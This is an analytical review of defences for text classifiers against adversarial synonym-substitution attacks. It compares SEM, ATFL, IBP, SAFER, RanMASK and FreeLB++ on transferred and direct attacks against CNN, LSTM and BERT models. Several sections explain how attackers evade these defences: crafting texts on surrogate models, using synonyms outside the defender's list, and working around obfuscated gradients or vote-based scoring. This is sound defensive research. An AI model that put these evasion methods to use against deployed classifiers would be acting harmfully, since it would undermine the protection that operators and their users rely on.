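The ATFL column comes from the ATFL paper and the augmentation column from the synonym-encoding paper. The PWWS figures that appear in both papers are identical, including those for the defended models, so the later paper does not repeat the experiment independently.

Every defence helped the CNN, the LSTM and the Bi-LSTM, most clearly in attacks between the LSTM and the Bi-LSTM. SEM and ATFL raised each one's accuracy on texts crafted to fool the other from 67.5% to between 90.0% and 91.5%. Augmentation and IBP also recovered most of the lost accuracy, with scores between 83.5% and 87.5%.

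Augmentation worked much better against transferred attacks than against direct ones. The augmented LSTM scored 87.5% on texts that PWWS had crafted on the CNN, but only 56.0% when PWWS attacked it directly. It also scored 89.0% and 88.0% on texts that GSA and GA had crafted on the CNN, so it had not simply learned to recognise PWWS. But all three attacks draw on the same kind of synonym list, so the LSTM may have learned to cope with particular swaps.

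The defended models were also tested on texts crafted on an undefended network of their own type, the closest surrogate in either paper. On PWWS texts from the undefended LSTM, the defended LSTM scored 90.5% with SEM or ATFL, 86.0% with augmentation and 85.0% with IBP. These are probably the hardest transfer tests in the two papers, but they lack a control, because the undefended LSTM's 30.0% on the same texts comes from a direct attack. Testing a second undefended LSTM, trained from a different random start, would have shown how much of the protection came from the defence.

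### Most of the gaps between defences are gaps in clean accuracy

On texts altered to fool the CNN, the LSTM scored 90.5% with SEM and 83.0% with IBP. Most of that 7.5-point gap was already present in the models' clean accuracy. The ATFL paper reports that on the original versions of the same 200 news items, the LSTM scored 90.5% with SEM and 84.5% with IBP, a gap of 6.0 points. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with IBP and not at all with SEM.

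The next table compares clean accuracy in the ATFL paper with the lowest accuracy on any set of transferred texts. It covers five attacks (GSA, PWWS, IGA, FGPM and an older gradient attack) and all three surrogates, including the undefended network of the same type as the target.

| Accuracy (%) | SEM, clean | SEM, lowest | IBP, clean | IBP, lowest | ATFL, clean | ATFL, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
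| CNN | 87.5 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| LSTM | 90.5 | 90.5 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Bi-LSTM | 91.0 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 89.5 | 89.0 |

No attack lowered a defended model's score by more than 2.5 points, or five texts out of 200. The undefended LSTM lost 23 points on PWWS texts from the Bi-LSTM. By this measure, all three defences stopped nearly all the attacks, though it helped that they used the same kind of synonym list as the attacker.

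The figures suggest that SEM and ATFL blocked transfer about equally well on the CNN and the LSTM, and that ATFL had slightly better clean accuracy on both. They do not support Wang and colleagues' claim in the ATFL paper that ATFL is "much more successful" than SEM and IBP at blocking transfer on these networks. With PWWS texts from an undefended CNN, the CNN scored 88.5% with ATFL and 87.0% with SEM, but ATFL had the same 1.5-point lead on the unaltered texts. On the LSTM, SEM's score never fell below its clean accuracy, while ATFL's fell by up to one point. Differences this small could easily be chance.

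Neither paper reports the augmented models' clean accuracy on the sample. On the full test set, the augmented LSTM scored 92.8%, almost the same as the undefended one. If the two also had the same accuracy on the sample, about 90.5%, then PWWS texts from other networks lowered the augmented LSTM's accuracy by about three points. Augmentation would then be slightly less effective against these texts than SEM or ATFL, but still far better than no defence.

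### On BERT, SEM often did worse than no defence

Wang and colleagues tested BERT with and without SEM on texts that three attacks had crafted on three other networks. BERT scored lower with SEM in eight of the nine tests and the same in the ninth. On PWWS texts from the LSTM, for example, it scored 90.5% with SEM and 93.0% without it. These results are less favourable to SEM than the paper's conclusion that it blocks the transfer of adversarial examples.

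The most likely explanation is that SEM caused more mistakes on ordinary wording than it prevented on altered wording. Few of the altered texts fooled BERT without SEM, so there were few mistakes to prevent. With SEM, BERT scored either 90.5% or 91.0% in all nine tests, whatever the attack or surrogate. This suggests that it got mostly the same items wrong each time, and would have got them wrong without the alterations.

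That explanation isn't certain without BERT's clean accuracy on the sample. On the full test set, SEM lowered clean accuracy by only half a point, to 94.1%. The gaps on transferred texts were up to 2.5 points, so for the explanation to hold, the sample would have to be unusually hard for SEM. That could happen by chance with 200 texts, and it would affect all nine tests because they reuse the same news items.

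Augmented BERT, by contrast, scored from 94.5% to 95.5% and beat undefended BERT every time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better generalisation, meaning the extra training data made the model better at classifying news in general. But its clean accuracy on the full test set was only 0.1 points higher than undefended BERT's, so better generalisation is probably not the only reason for the gain on altered texts. The extra data consisted of texts with swapped synonyms, and training on that kind of wording may also have helped.

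SEM looks more useful when the surrogate is BERT itself. PWWS lowered undefended BERT's accuracy to 68.0%, and BERT with SEM scored 90.5% on the same texts. There was no second undefended BERT for comparison, so SEM's benefit can only be estimated roughly. If undefended BERT began at about 94.5% on the sample, PWWS fooled it on 53 texts. Yuan and colleagues found that PWWS texts crafted on one BERT-family model fooled others in the family 39.6% of the time. At that rate, 21 of the 53 would also have fooled a second undefended BERT, lowering its accuracy to about 84%. SEM would then have raised accuracy by six or seven points, and augmentation, which scored 94.5%, by about ten.

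So SEM's value for BERT depends on the attacker's surrogate. It probably helps against someone who downloads BERT, which is the more serious threat, but an operator would have been better off without it against someone who uses a small word-based network.

### When the protection is worth its cost

The break-even formula used earlier for PubDef gives the share of attacked texts above which each defence reduces total mistakes. The table uses the loss of clean accuracy on the full AG News test set and the gain on attacked texts in the PWWS results.

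| Defence | LSTM: clean loss | LSTM: gain on texts from the CNN | LSTM: break-even share | CNN: clean loss | CNN: gain on texts from the LSTM | CNN: break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | −0.2 | 17.0 | 0% | 0.1 | 6.0 | 2% |
| ATFL | 0.6 | 20.0 | 3% | 0.5 | 6.0 | 8% |
| SEM | 1.7 | 20.0 | 8% | 2.6 | 4.0 | 39% |
| IBP | 6.3 | 12.5 | 34% | 2.9 | 4.5 | 39% |

The thresholds for the CNN are very uncertain because its gains amount to only 8 to 12 texts. Even so, the ranking is surprising. SEM and ATFL gave the LSTM the same protection, but SEM needs more than twice as many attacks before its gains outweigh its loss of clean accuracy. Augmentation, which both papers treat as a weak defence, has the lowest threshold on both networks because it barely reduces clean accuracy. An operator who faced only these transfer attacks could reasonably choose it.

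SEM has the advantage of training much faster than ATFL or IBP. Yang and colleagues timed one pass through the 1.4 million training texts of Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions and answers sorted into ten topics. A bidirectional LSTM took 13 minutes with no defence, 16 with SEM, 573 with ATFL and 953 with IBP. SEM also added no measurable time to BERT's training, while Wang and colleagues did not extend ATFL to BERT.

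### Have others repeated the tests?

Yang and colleagues tested SEM, ATFL and IBP again in 2022 to compare them with a new defence that moves the vectors of synonyms closer together. They used 1,000 texts from each of three datasets, which is a better sample than 200. But all three researchers had worked on both SEM and ATFL, so this was not an independent check. They also attacked every model directly and did not use AG News, so their tests cannot confirm the transfer results. SEM did worse than in its original paper, which they attributed to letting the attacker choose from eight synonyms per word instead of four.

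Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, propose a defence based on growth bound matrices. Each entry is an upper limit on how fast one output can change as one input changes, and training penalises the sum of the entries. Their main table compares this defence with SEM, ATFL, IBP and one other method on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers. All 64 figures for the four older defences match, to the last decimal place, those Yang and colleagues published three years earlier. Separate training runs would almost never agree so exactly, so the figures are not new evidence about SEM or ATFL.

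Bouri and Saoud also tested their defence only by direct attack. A valid certificate would make up for that, since it would cover transferred texts too. They report "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, but the same number appears in their table as a Bi-LSTM's accuracy under one attack, a search method called particle swarm optimisation. GA lowered the same model's accuracy to 77.8%. The 84.3% is therefore only the model's accuracy under particle swarm optimisation, and other attacks can lower it further.

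### What recent defence papers test

Two other recent benchmarks also mainly use direct attacks. Wang and Lin ran the TextFooler and TextBugger attacks on every defended model. They left out SEM, ATFL and IBP because they wanted defences that need no synonym list and work with any network. They improved on earlier practice by attacking the entire test set instead of a small sample.

A transfer test would have been especially useful for the defence that did best in their benchmark. This defence trains the model to be less confident, by an amount that varies with the text. On the short film reviews of the MR dataset, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 3.9% to 38.1%. Because TextFooler relies on the model's confidence, a defence that alters confidence might stop the search without making the model better at classifying altered texts. Wang and Lin argue that their method instead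 removes a false appearance of robustness that overconfident models have. Testing the defence on texts crafted against an undefended BERT would help settle the question, because the search for those texts never uses the defended model's confidence.

The second benchmark, *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025), uses "transfer models" in its title to mean pre-trained models adapted to a new task, not models facing transfer attacks. It tested five such models on Bangla sentiment classification, using five attacks and three versions of adversarial training. The most effective version trained on examples from every family of attack, but the strongest attack, which uses a language model to suggest replacement words, still succeeded 51.7% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues had not yet run the same tests on undefended models, so their results rank the defences but don't measure how much any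 of them helped.

None of their tests used texts crafted on a surrogate, but two of the attacks are similar to transfer attacks. One paraphrases a sentence, and the other translates it into English and back. Both produce the new text without consulting any classifier, including the target, and then check whether the target's answer changes. They succeeded against the adversarially trained models 15.3% and 21.5% of the time on average. Some of those successes may not be genuine, because the printed examples include a paraphrase that changed the meaning of the sentence, and no human readers checked the rest.

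Adding a transfer test to benchmarks like these would take little extra work. Wang and Lin had already attacked undefended versions of BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, DeBERTa, to get their baseline figures. They could have tested every defended model on the resulting texts without running any new attacks.

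## What if the attacker's synonyms differ from the defender's?

In their AG News transfer tests, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender different models. In the synonym-encoding paper, both sides' synonyms came from the same word vectors. This is probably also true of the ATFL paper, but its main text does not name the synonym list used for the older attacks.

A real attacker could take synonyms from WordNet, a printed thesaurus or a language model instead of the defender's list. Suppose SEM gives "firm" and "corporation" the code "company", but its list doesn't link "company" with "outfit". An attacker who replaces "company" with "outfit" then changes the classifier's input. The vector for "outfit" may also lie outside IBP's box for "company", and ATFL would not have trained on the swap. The classifier might still label the text correctly, but none of these defences was designed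 to ensure that for this swap.

Some attacks don't use a fixed list of synonyms. BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest words that fit the sentence, so the replacements for a word vary with its context. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, point out that no defender can know the replacements in advance.

### Three more defences that use a list

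Three other defences also depend on a synonym list, and researchers have tested them both with the attacker's list and with a different one.

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) introduces ASCC, a form of adversarial training. For each word, ASCC takes a weighted average of the vectors of the word and its listed synonyms, and searches for the weights that most mislead the model. The model then learns to give the same answer for the weighted averages as for the original words.

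These blends cover less space than IBP's boxes. In the earlier example, the box around two synonyms that scored 0.7 and 0.5 also contained a point that scored 0.1. Every weighted average of the two words lies on the line between them, where the score never falls below 0.5. ASCC also penalises blends that are far from any single real synonym. Removing this penalty lowered a CNN's accuracy under PWWS on IMDB from 75.7% to 61.6%. However, ASCC offers no proof of robustness.

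Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) trains on similar blends but starts from random weights. To classify a text, it combines the model's predictions on several randomly altered versions.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) also classifies many random versions of each text. It replaces every word with a random choice from up to 100 related words and outputs the label the classifier gives most often. It works with any classifier, including BERT, and can certify its answers.

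### A benchmark with separate lists

In the benchmark *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Zongyi Li and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender different synonym lists. They used BERT to test ten existing defences, including these three, and a new one called FreeLB++. They attacked each defended model directly with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which also replaces words one at a time.

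The benchmark limits the attacker in four ways:

- The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, according to a program that compares the meanings of sentences.
- Each word has at most 50 possible replacements.
- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item or 10% in an IMDB review. For texts of average length, that is 13 and 20 words.
- The attacker may query the model at most 50 times per word of the text, or 2,200 times for an average news item.

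The team built the attacker's synonym list from counter-fitted vectors and the defender's from ordinary GloVe vectors. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also had an entry in the attacker's. For those words, the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

These figures may overstate how similar the lists are, because they measure the share of the defender's synonyms that the attacker also lists. If the defender listed 10 synonyms for a word and the attacker listed 50, a 73% overlap would mean the defender had prepared for only about seven of the attacker's 50 options.

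The team retrained SAFER, DNE and ASCC with the attacker's synonym list to measure the effect of the list alone. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) under attack on 1,000 AG News items.

| Defence | TextFooler, attacker's list | TextFooler, separate list | TextBugger, attacker's list | TextBugger, separate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
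| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

Undefended BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler. SAFER raised this by 27.5 points when it used the attacker's synonym list but by only 12.7 when it used its own, a 54% loss of benefit. ASCC also lost 54%, and DNE lost 63%. Chance cannot explain these losses, since even ASCC's drop of 10.8 points is about five standard errors.

The lists differed in quality as well as content, which may account for part of the loss. Ordinary GloVe vectors often place antonyms close together, so the defender's list probably contained more false synonyms. A fairer comparison would give the defender a different list of similar quality, such as one from WordNet. However, all three defences scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher on unaltered texts with the separate list.

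The benchmark does not include SEM or ATFL, but Yang and colleagues retested SEM against an attacker with more synonyms per word. Under PWWS on IMDB, a CNN with SEM scored 71.1% in the synonym-encoding paper and 62.2% in the retest, while a Bi-LSTM with SEM fell from 76.1% to 61.9%. Bouri and Saoud reprint the retest figures. The drop suggests that SEM protects less well when the attacker has more synonyms, though other differences between the two experiments may have contributed.

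A longer synonym list can cover more of the attacker's options, but treating more words as interchangeable removes information that the classifier needs. Dong and colleagues merged all words connected by a chain of synonyms. No listed swap could then affect the model, but its clean accuracy on IMDB was only 71.3%, compared with 82.5% with ASCC. When Ye and colleagues increased SAFER's choice of related words from 100 to 1,000, a CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 88.1% to 67.5%.

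### What a certificate covers

Let S(x) be the set of all texts that an attacker can make from x with the listed synonyms. If y is the correct label, a certificate from IBP or SAFER means that

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

The surrogate does not appear in this statement, which is why a certificate covers transferred texts as fully as direct attacks.

But a single unlisted replacement puts x′ outside S(x), where the certificate guarantees nothing. If the defender's list contained 70% of the attacker's replacements, and the attacker changed five words independently, all five replacements would be on the list only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time. The classifier may still label the other 83% of texts correctly, but there is no proof that it will.

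SAFER's certificate depends on how much the random replacements for a word overlap with those for its synonyms. If "big" and "large" have 95 of their 100 replacements in common, swapping one for the other barely changes the random versions that the classifier receives. For each word, let q be the smallest such overlap with any of its listed synonyms. Swapping any number of words can then change the probability of a label by at most

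Q = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

The correct label could lose up to Q and its closest rival could gain up to Q, so SAFER certifies a text when the correct label leads by more than 2Q. If a text has three replaceable words with overlaps of 0.95, Q is 0.14 and the required lead is 0.29. With ten such words, the required lead is 0.80.

On IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews for BERT with SAFER. In the benchmark, where the attacker used a different synonym list, the same defence scored only 39.5% on IMDB under TextFooler. The two results are compatible because the certificates never covered words missing from SAFER's list. However, the difference in lists may not explain the whole gap. The benchmark averaged the classifier's raw scores over 16 random versions instead of counting labels, so the certificate would not strictly apply even to listed synonyms. Bouri and Saoud report an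 even lower score for SAFER under TextFooler on IMDB, 9.5%, so its true accuracy in this setting is uncertain.

Ye and colleagues leave what they call "out-of-list" attacks to future work. They suggest adding an "unknown word" symbol to every synonym set as a simple first step.

### RanMASK: any replacement, but only a few words

RanMASK, from Zeng and colleagues, doesn't need a synonym list. It makes many copies of the text, hides random words in each, and combines the classifier's predictions on all the copies. If an attacker changes only a few words, most copies will hide at least some of them. The classifier trains on texts with hidden words, so it learns to classify a text from the words that remain.

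Its certificate covers any change to a limited number of words, including misspellings. A text qualifies if

p − β × Δ > 0.5.

Here p is the share of copies of the original text that receive the correct label, and Δ is the chance that a copy shows at least one of the changed words. β is the share of correct labels among only those copies of the original text that show at least one changed position. Zeng and colleagues use p as their estimate of β.

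Hiding 90% of the words in a 43-word news item leaves four visible. If the attacker changes five words, a copy has about a 60% chance of hiding all five, so Δ is 0.40. The condition becomes 0.60 × p > 0.5, which holds when the classifier correctly labels more than about 84% of the copies.

This proof is weaker than it looks because the estimate of β is an average over randomly chosen words, while an attacker would change the most informative ones. Copies that show those words are more likely than average to get the correct label, so β may be higher than p. Setting β to 1 removes the problem, but the classifier would then have to label 90% of the copies correctly.

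The published results also seem to overstate by one the number of word changes the defence can withstand. Zeng and colleagues report that with 40% of the words hidden, most AG News items are safe against a change to any one word. But each word is then visible in about 60% of the copies, so the condition would be 0.40 × p > 0.5, which is impossible. Their printed algorithm raises the number of changed words until the condition fails, then returns that failing number, which would explain the error. Their main result is that over half of AG News items are safe against changes to any five words when 90% are hidden, but the correct number is probably four.

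RanMASK lowers accuracy on clean text. On AG News, clean accuracy was 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden. The loss is greater for sentiment, which may depend on a single word such as "love". On SST-2's short film reviews, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) also found that RanMASK lost more clean accuracy than other defences. RanMASK also slows each prediction, because the classifier must process every copy. Zeng and colleagues used 100 copies per text in their attack tests. To certify a text, they used 1,000 copies to predict its label and 5,000 to check the condition above.

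Some of RanMASK's apparent robustness may come from making the attacker's search harder. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a model with random masking was most robust with a single masked copy and became more vulnerable with more copies. A single copy gives noisy scores, which mislead an attacker who relies on small changes in them. That noise would not hinder a transfer attacker, who never uses the target's scores to craft the text.

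Later work has kept the basic method. *MaskPure* (2024) hides fewer words to save computation, but its reported certificates on AG News cover at most two changed words. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents.

### FreeLB++: training without a list

FreeLB++ is a form of adversarial training that shifts the word vectors themselves instead of choosing synonyms. It starts with a small shift δ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that most increases the training loss:

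δ ← δ + α × g / ‖g‖,

where g is the gradient and α is the step size. The model then trains on the shifted vectors. An older method, FreeLB, keeps the shift within a small fixed distance. Zongyi Li and colleagues removed that limit and took more steps, 30 for AG News and 10 for IMDB. The shifts need not land on real words, so the defender does not have to guess which synonyms an attacker will use.

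The next table compares BERT's accuracy (%) under the main defences in the benchmark. Defences that need a synonym list use a different one from the attacker's.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
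| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ did best under TextFooler on both datasets, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of undefended BERT. It takes more computation to train, because each batch requires many gradient calculations instead of one. It also provides no certificate, and six of the other ten defences beat it under BERT-Attack on AG News. The comparison may favour FreeLB++ a little, because its designers ran the benchmark and used 30 steps on AG News, the number at which its accuracy under attack peaked.

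A defence that uses no synonym list does not always protect better than one whose list differs from the attacker's. On IMDB, SAFER used a different list from the attacker's but still came second to FreeLB++ under all three attacks, and it was well ahead of RanMASK under TextFooler. Even with the attacker's list, SAFER does not always beat RanMASK. Under TextFooler, SAFER's accuracy was 46.6% to RanMASK's 37.9% in the benchmark, but 26.1% to RanMASK's 47.3% in Zeng and colleagues' own AG News tests. TextFooler was more damaging in those tests, reducing undefended BERT's accuracy to 5.6%.

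### From direct attacks to transferred ones

All these comparisons used direct attacks, so the effect of a different synonym list on transferred texts has to be inferred. The effect is probably smaller, because a transfer attacker chooses replacements that fool the surrogate without learning which of them the defence covers. A direct attacker tries each replacement on the defended model and keeps the ones that work, which will often be the ones missing from the defender's list.

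Suppose a transferred text contains three replacements, and each independently has a 50% chance of being on the defender's list. All three would be missing from the list in only one text out of eight, so the defence would counter at least one replacement in the other seven. That may be enough to restore the correct label, because the attacker stopped making changes as soon as the surrogate misclassified the text.

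A different synonym list also cannot remove more protection than the defence gave. The loss could matter for an LSTM facing texts crafted against a CNN, but the defence gave BERT little protection against texts crafted against the word-based networks.

An attacker who knows the defender's list could do more damage. They could remove every listed synonym from their own options and craft the text on a surrogate using only what remains, still without querying the target. But they would have fewer words to choose from, so the attack would fail more often on the surrogate.

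Wang and colleagues crafted their attacks on a different model from the target but used the defender's synonym list, while the benchmark attacked the target directly with a different list. Researchers could easily extend these experiments to test both changes at once by crafting texts on an undefended CNN with WordNet synonyms and submitting them to LSTMs with and without SEM. Yuan and colleagues' results show that such texts often fool undefended LSTMs.

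## Does surviving transferred attacks show that a defence is robust?

A defence can withstand almost every transferred text in a test and still fail badly under direct attack. The word-based CNN is the clearest example. Wang and colleagues ran PWWS directly against each defended CNN and also tested it on texts that PWWS had altered to fool an undefended CNN or LSTM. The table shows the CNN's accuracy (%) on AG News. The ATFL row comes from the ATFL paper and the rest from the synonym-encoding paper.

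| Defence on the CNN | Direct attack | Texts from an undefended CNN | Texts from an undefended LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | – | 83.0 |
| Augmentation | 52.0 | 86.5 | 89.0 |
| SEM | 80.5 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| IBP | 86.0 | 87.0 | 87.5 |
| ATFL | 88.0 | 88.5 | 89.0 |

On attack texts transferred from the LSTM, the four defences are within two percentage points of each other, or four news items out of 200, and augmentation ties with ATFL for first place. Under direct attack, they are up to 36 points apart and augmentation comes last, making 69 more mistakes than it does on texts transferred from the undefended CNN.

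Augmentation has the same weakness on the LSTM and the Bi-LSTM. For example, the augmented Bi-LSTM scored 85.5% on adversarial texts made to fool an undefended Bi-LSTM, but 53.5% under direct attack. IBP's gap was small on the CNN but larger on the Bi-LSTM, which scored 87.0% on the transferred texts and 75.5% under direct attack.

Define a model's true accuracy under attack as the share of texts that it labels correctly whatever allowed substitutions the attacker makes. Nobody can usually compute this number, but it lies between two others:

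certified share ≤ true accuracy under attack ≤ lowest accuracy under any attack tried.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, warn that the upper limit on accuracy under attack may be far too high, because a better attack may exist. For the augmented CNN, PWWS texts generated against an undefended CNN put the limit at 86.5%, but running GA directly on the augmented CNN lowers it to 48.0%. The 86.5% is still useful as an estimate of how the model would do against an attacker who has only an undefended CNN to work with.

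### Why augmentation passes one test and fails the other

Augmentation adds training texts crafted on an undefended model, so a transfer test that uses an undefended surrogate of the same type is close to an ordinary test on new texts like those in the training set. Carlini and colleagues warn that using one attack for both training and testing probably overstates robustness. The augmented CNN also scored 86.0% on GSA texts and 85.5% on GA texts from the undefended CNN, so changing the attack made little difference here. All of these texts exploit the weaknesses of an undefended CNN, which the augmented model has learned to handle.

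A direct attack searches for the weaknesses that remain after retraining. Suppose a news item has ten replaceable words with four synonyms each, which gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible versions, counting the original words. If the retrained model mislabels one in every thousand, a version chosen for its effect on an unrelated model will fool the retrained model only about 0.1% of the time. But about 9,800 versions would still fool it, and an attacker who can read the model's confidence scores has a good chance of finding one.

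Real transferred texts are not random picks, because models share some weaknesses, but they often fool the surrogate only narrowly. In the ATFL paper, Wang and colleagues show two questions from Yahoo! Answers, each altered separately to fool a CNN, an LSTM and a Bi-LSTM. Before the attack, the surrogates had 58.7% to 88.3% confidence in the correct label. Afterwards, they had only 43.6% to 57.3% confidence in the wrong one. A target that processes the words slightly differently could easily classify such a text correctly. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend crafting examples that the surrogate mislabels with high confidence.

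They treat withstanding attacks that ignore the defence as only a minimum requirement. Augmentation met that minimum on AG News. On IMDB, it barely helped against direct attack, raising the CNN's accuracy under PWWS from 4.4% to 5.3%. Wang and colleagues ran no transfer tests on IMDB, so we don't know whether augmentation would have done well against transferred attacks there.

### When the direct attack is the misleading test

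A defence can also survive a direct attack without being robust, because it can hide useful gradients or scores even though many texts would still fool the model.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image-classifier defences that a leading conference had accepted and found that seven depended on unusable gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly. When tested without added adversarial training, four of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack.

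They found three causes and a way round each:

- **Missing or wrong gradients.** The defence includes a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real step to get the model's output but substitutes a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- **Random gradients.** The defence alters the input or the network at random, so the gradient changes from run to run. The attacker averages it over many runs.
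- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence puts the input through a very long computation, which shrinks or inflates the gradient until it is useless. The attacker rewrites the search so that it avoids that computation.

Some text defences also have features that can hide gradients. SAFER and RanMASK use randomness, and SEM's lookup table has no gradient. However, hidden gradients do not seem to be SEM's main protection. If they were, FGPM, which uses gradients, should have been much less effective than attacks that use only confidence scores. Instead, FGPM reduced the accuracy of the CNN with SEM to 78.5%, while the score-based attacks GSA, PWWS and the improved genetic algorithm (IGA) reduced it to between 80.0% and 80.5%.

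Transferred texts can expose a defence of this kind. Athalye and colleagues count it as a warning sign if an attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access. The four word-level defences almost never show this sign. Transferred texts did better than the same attack run directly in only two of the published comparisons, by a single text each time. Both comparisons used an older gradient attack on the CNN with IBP.

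Carlini and colleagues recommend checking each example separately, because averages can hide examples on which a transferred attack succeeds and the direct attack fails. The CNN with ATFL correctly labelled 178 of the 200 unaltered news items, 176 under direct PWWS and 177 when the PWWS texts were made against the undefended CNN. The published totals don't show whether the item lost to the transferred attack was also one of the two lost to the direct attack. If it was not, the direct attack missed a weakness.

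Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

Researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the five signs as free of gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise. The transfer check has a further weakness in the word-level experiments, where all the surrogates were undefended. The transferred texts may therefore have been too weak to expose any flaw in the defence.

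### Votes in place of scores

*Searching for an Effective Defender* gives the clearest example of a text defence that hides useful scores. SAFER and RanMASK classify many random versions of a text and then combine the predictions. They can either average the classifier's raw scores or count each predicted label as a vote and report the share of votes as the confidence. Zongyi Li and colleagues tried both methods with BERT on AG News.

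| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | TextFooler, averaged scores | TextFooler, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5 | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

Voting raised SAFER's accuracy under attack by 46.8 points and left its clean accuracy unchanged. (The same comparison includes a column for TextBugger, but some of its figures match the main table's results for BERT-Attack, so the TextFooler figures are safer.)

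Suppose SAFER makes 100 versions of a business story, and the classifier's average confidence in "business" is 0.95. Replacing one word lowers it to 0.80. If SAFER reports the average confidence, TextFooler detects the drop, keeps the replacement and moves on to the next word. If SAFER reports the share of votes instead, the classifier still labels all 100 versions "business", so the reported confidence stays at 100%. TextFooler then detects no drop and leaves that word unchanged, even if this replacement and two more would have flipped the label.

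Zongyi Li and colleagues give this explanation, and the results for RanMASK fit it. When RanMASK hides 5% of the words, the versions are nearly identical and tend to vote together, so the attacker learns little from the share of votes. When it hides 90%, the versions differ much more and probably disagree more often, so the attacker learns more. Voting adds 47.1 points when 5% of the words are hidden and 10.0 when 90% are.

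They recommend averaged scores for anyone who wants to prove that a defence works. Voting may still help an operator, because an attacker who learns nothing from the scores must use a label-only method, which takes many more queries. Voting would not help against an attacker who crafts the text on another model.

A transfer test could show how much of the 78.6% accuracy reflects robustness. TextFooler has already produced about 625 texts per thousand that fool SAFER with averaged scores, and researchers could submit its altered texts to SAFER with votes. Accuracy should be close to 31.8% if voting only disrupts the search, but much nearer to 78.6% if voting corrects the classifier's mistakes. The benchmark doesn't include this test because all its attacks are direct.

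The choice of surrogate would matter in this test. Texts crafted on undefended BERT might fail against SAFER whether it votes or averages scores, in which case the test would provide little evidence about voting. SAFER with averaged scores is a far better surrogate because it differs from the target only in how it combines the results. An attacker could train a similar model and send the target only the finished text.

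### Does ATFL resist the attacks or only mislead them?

ATFL's results are unusually steady across attacks. Wang and colleagues ran five attacks directly against the CNN with ATFL, and its accuracy was 88.0% under each. On DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, its accuracy was 98.0% with no attack and under all five. Perhaps very few texts can be attacked successfully with the allowed substitutions, or perhaps all five searches are failing in the same way.

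The pairing term in ATFL's training is a reason to suspect the second explanation, because it steadies the model's raw scores and the attacks look for changes in the model's outputs. If the scores stay steady for every allowed combination of synonyms, the label cannot change and the model is robust. But training steadies the scores only on the altered texts that FGPM finds, so the scores might barely change after any single replacement while the model still mislabels some combinations. IGA tries many combinations at once and did no better than the other attacks, which is modest evidence in ATFL's favour.

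Steady accuracy alone is not a reason for suspicion. The CNN with IBP scored between 86.0% and 87.5% under the same attacks, and IBP trains a model to keep its output scores within provable limits. ATFL was also less steady on Yahoo! Answers, where the CNN's accuracy fell from 72.0% to between 62.5% and 69.0%, so the attacks can expose some of its mistakes.

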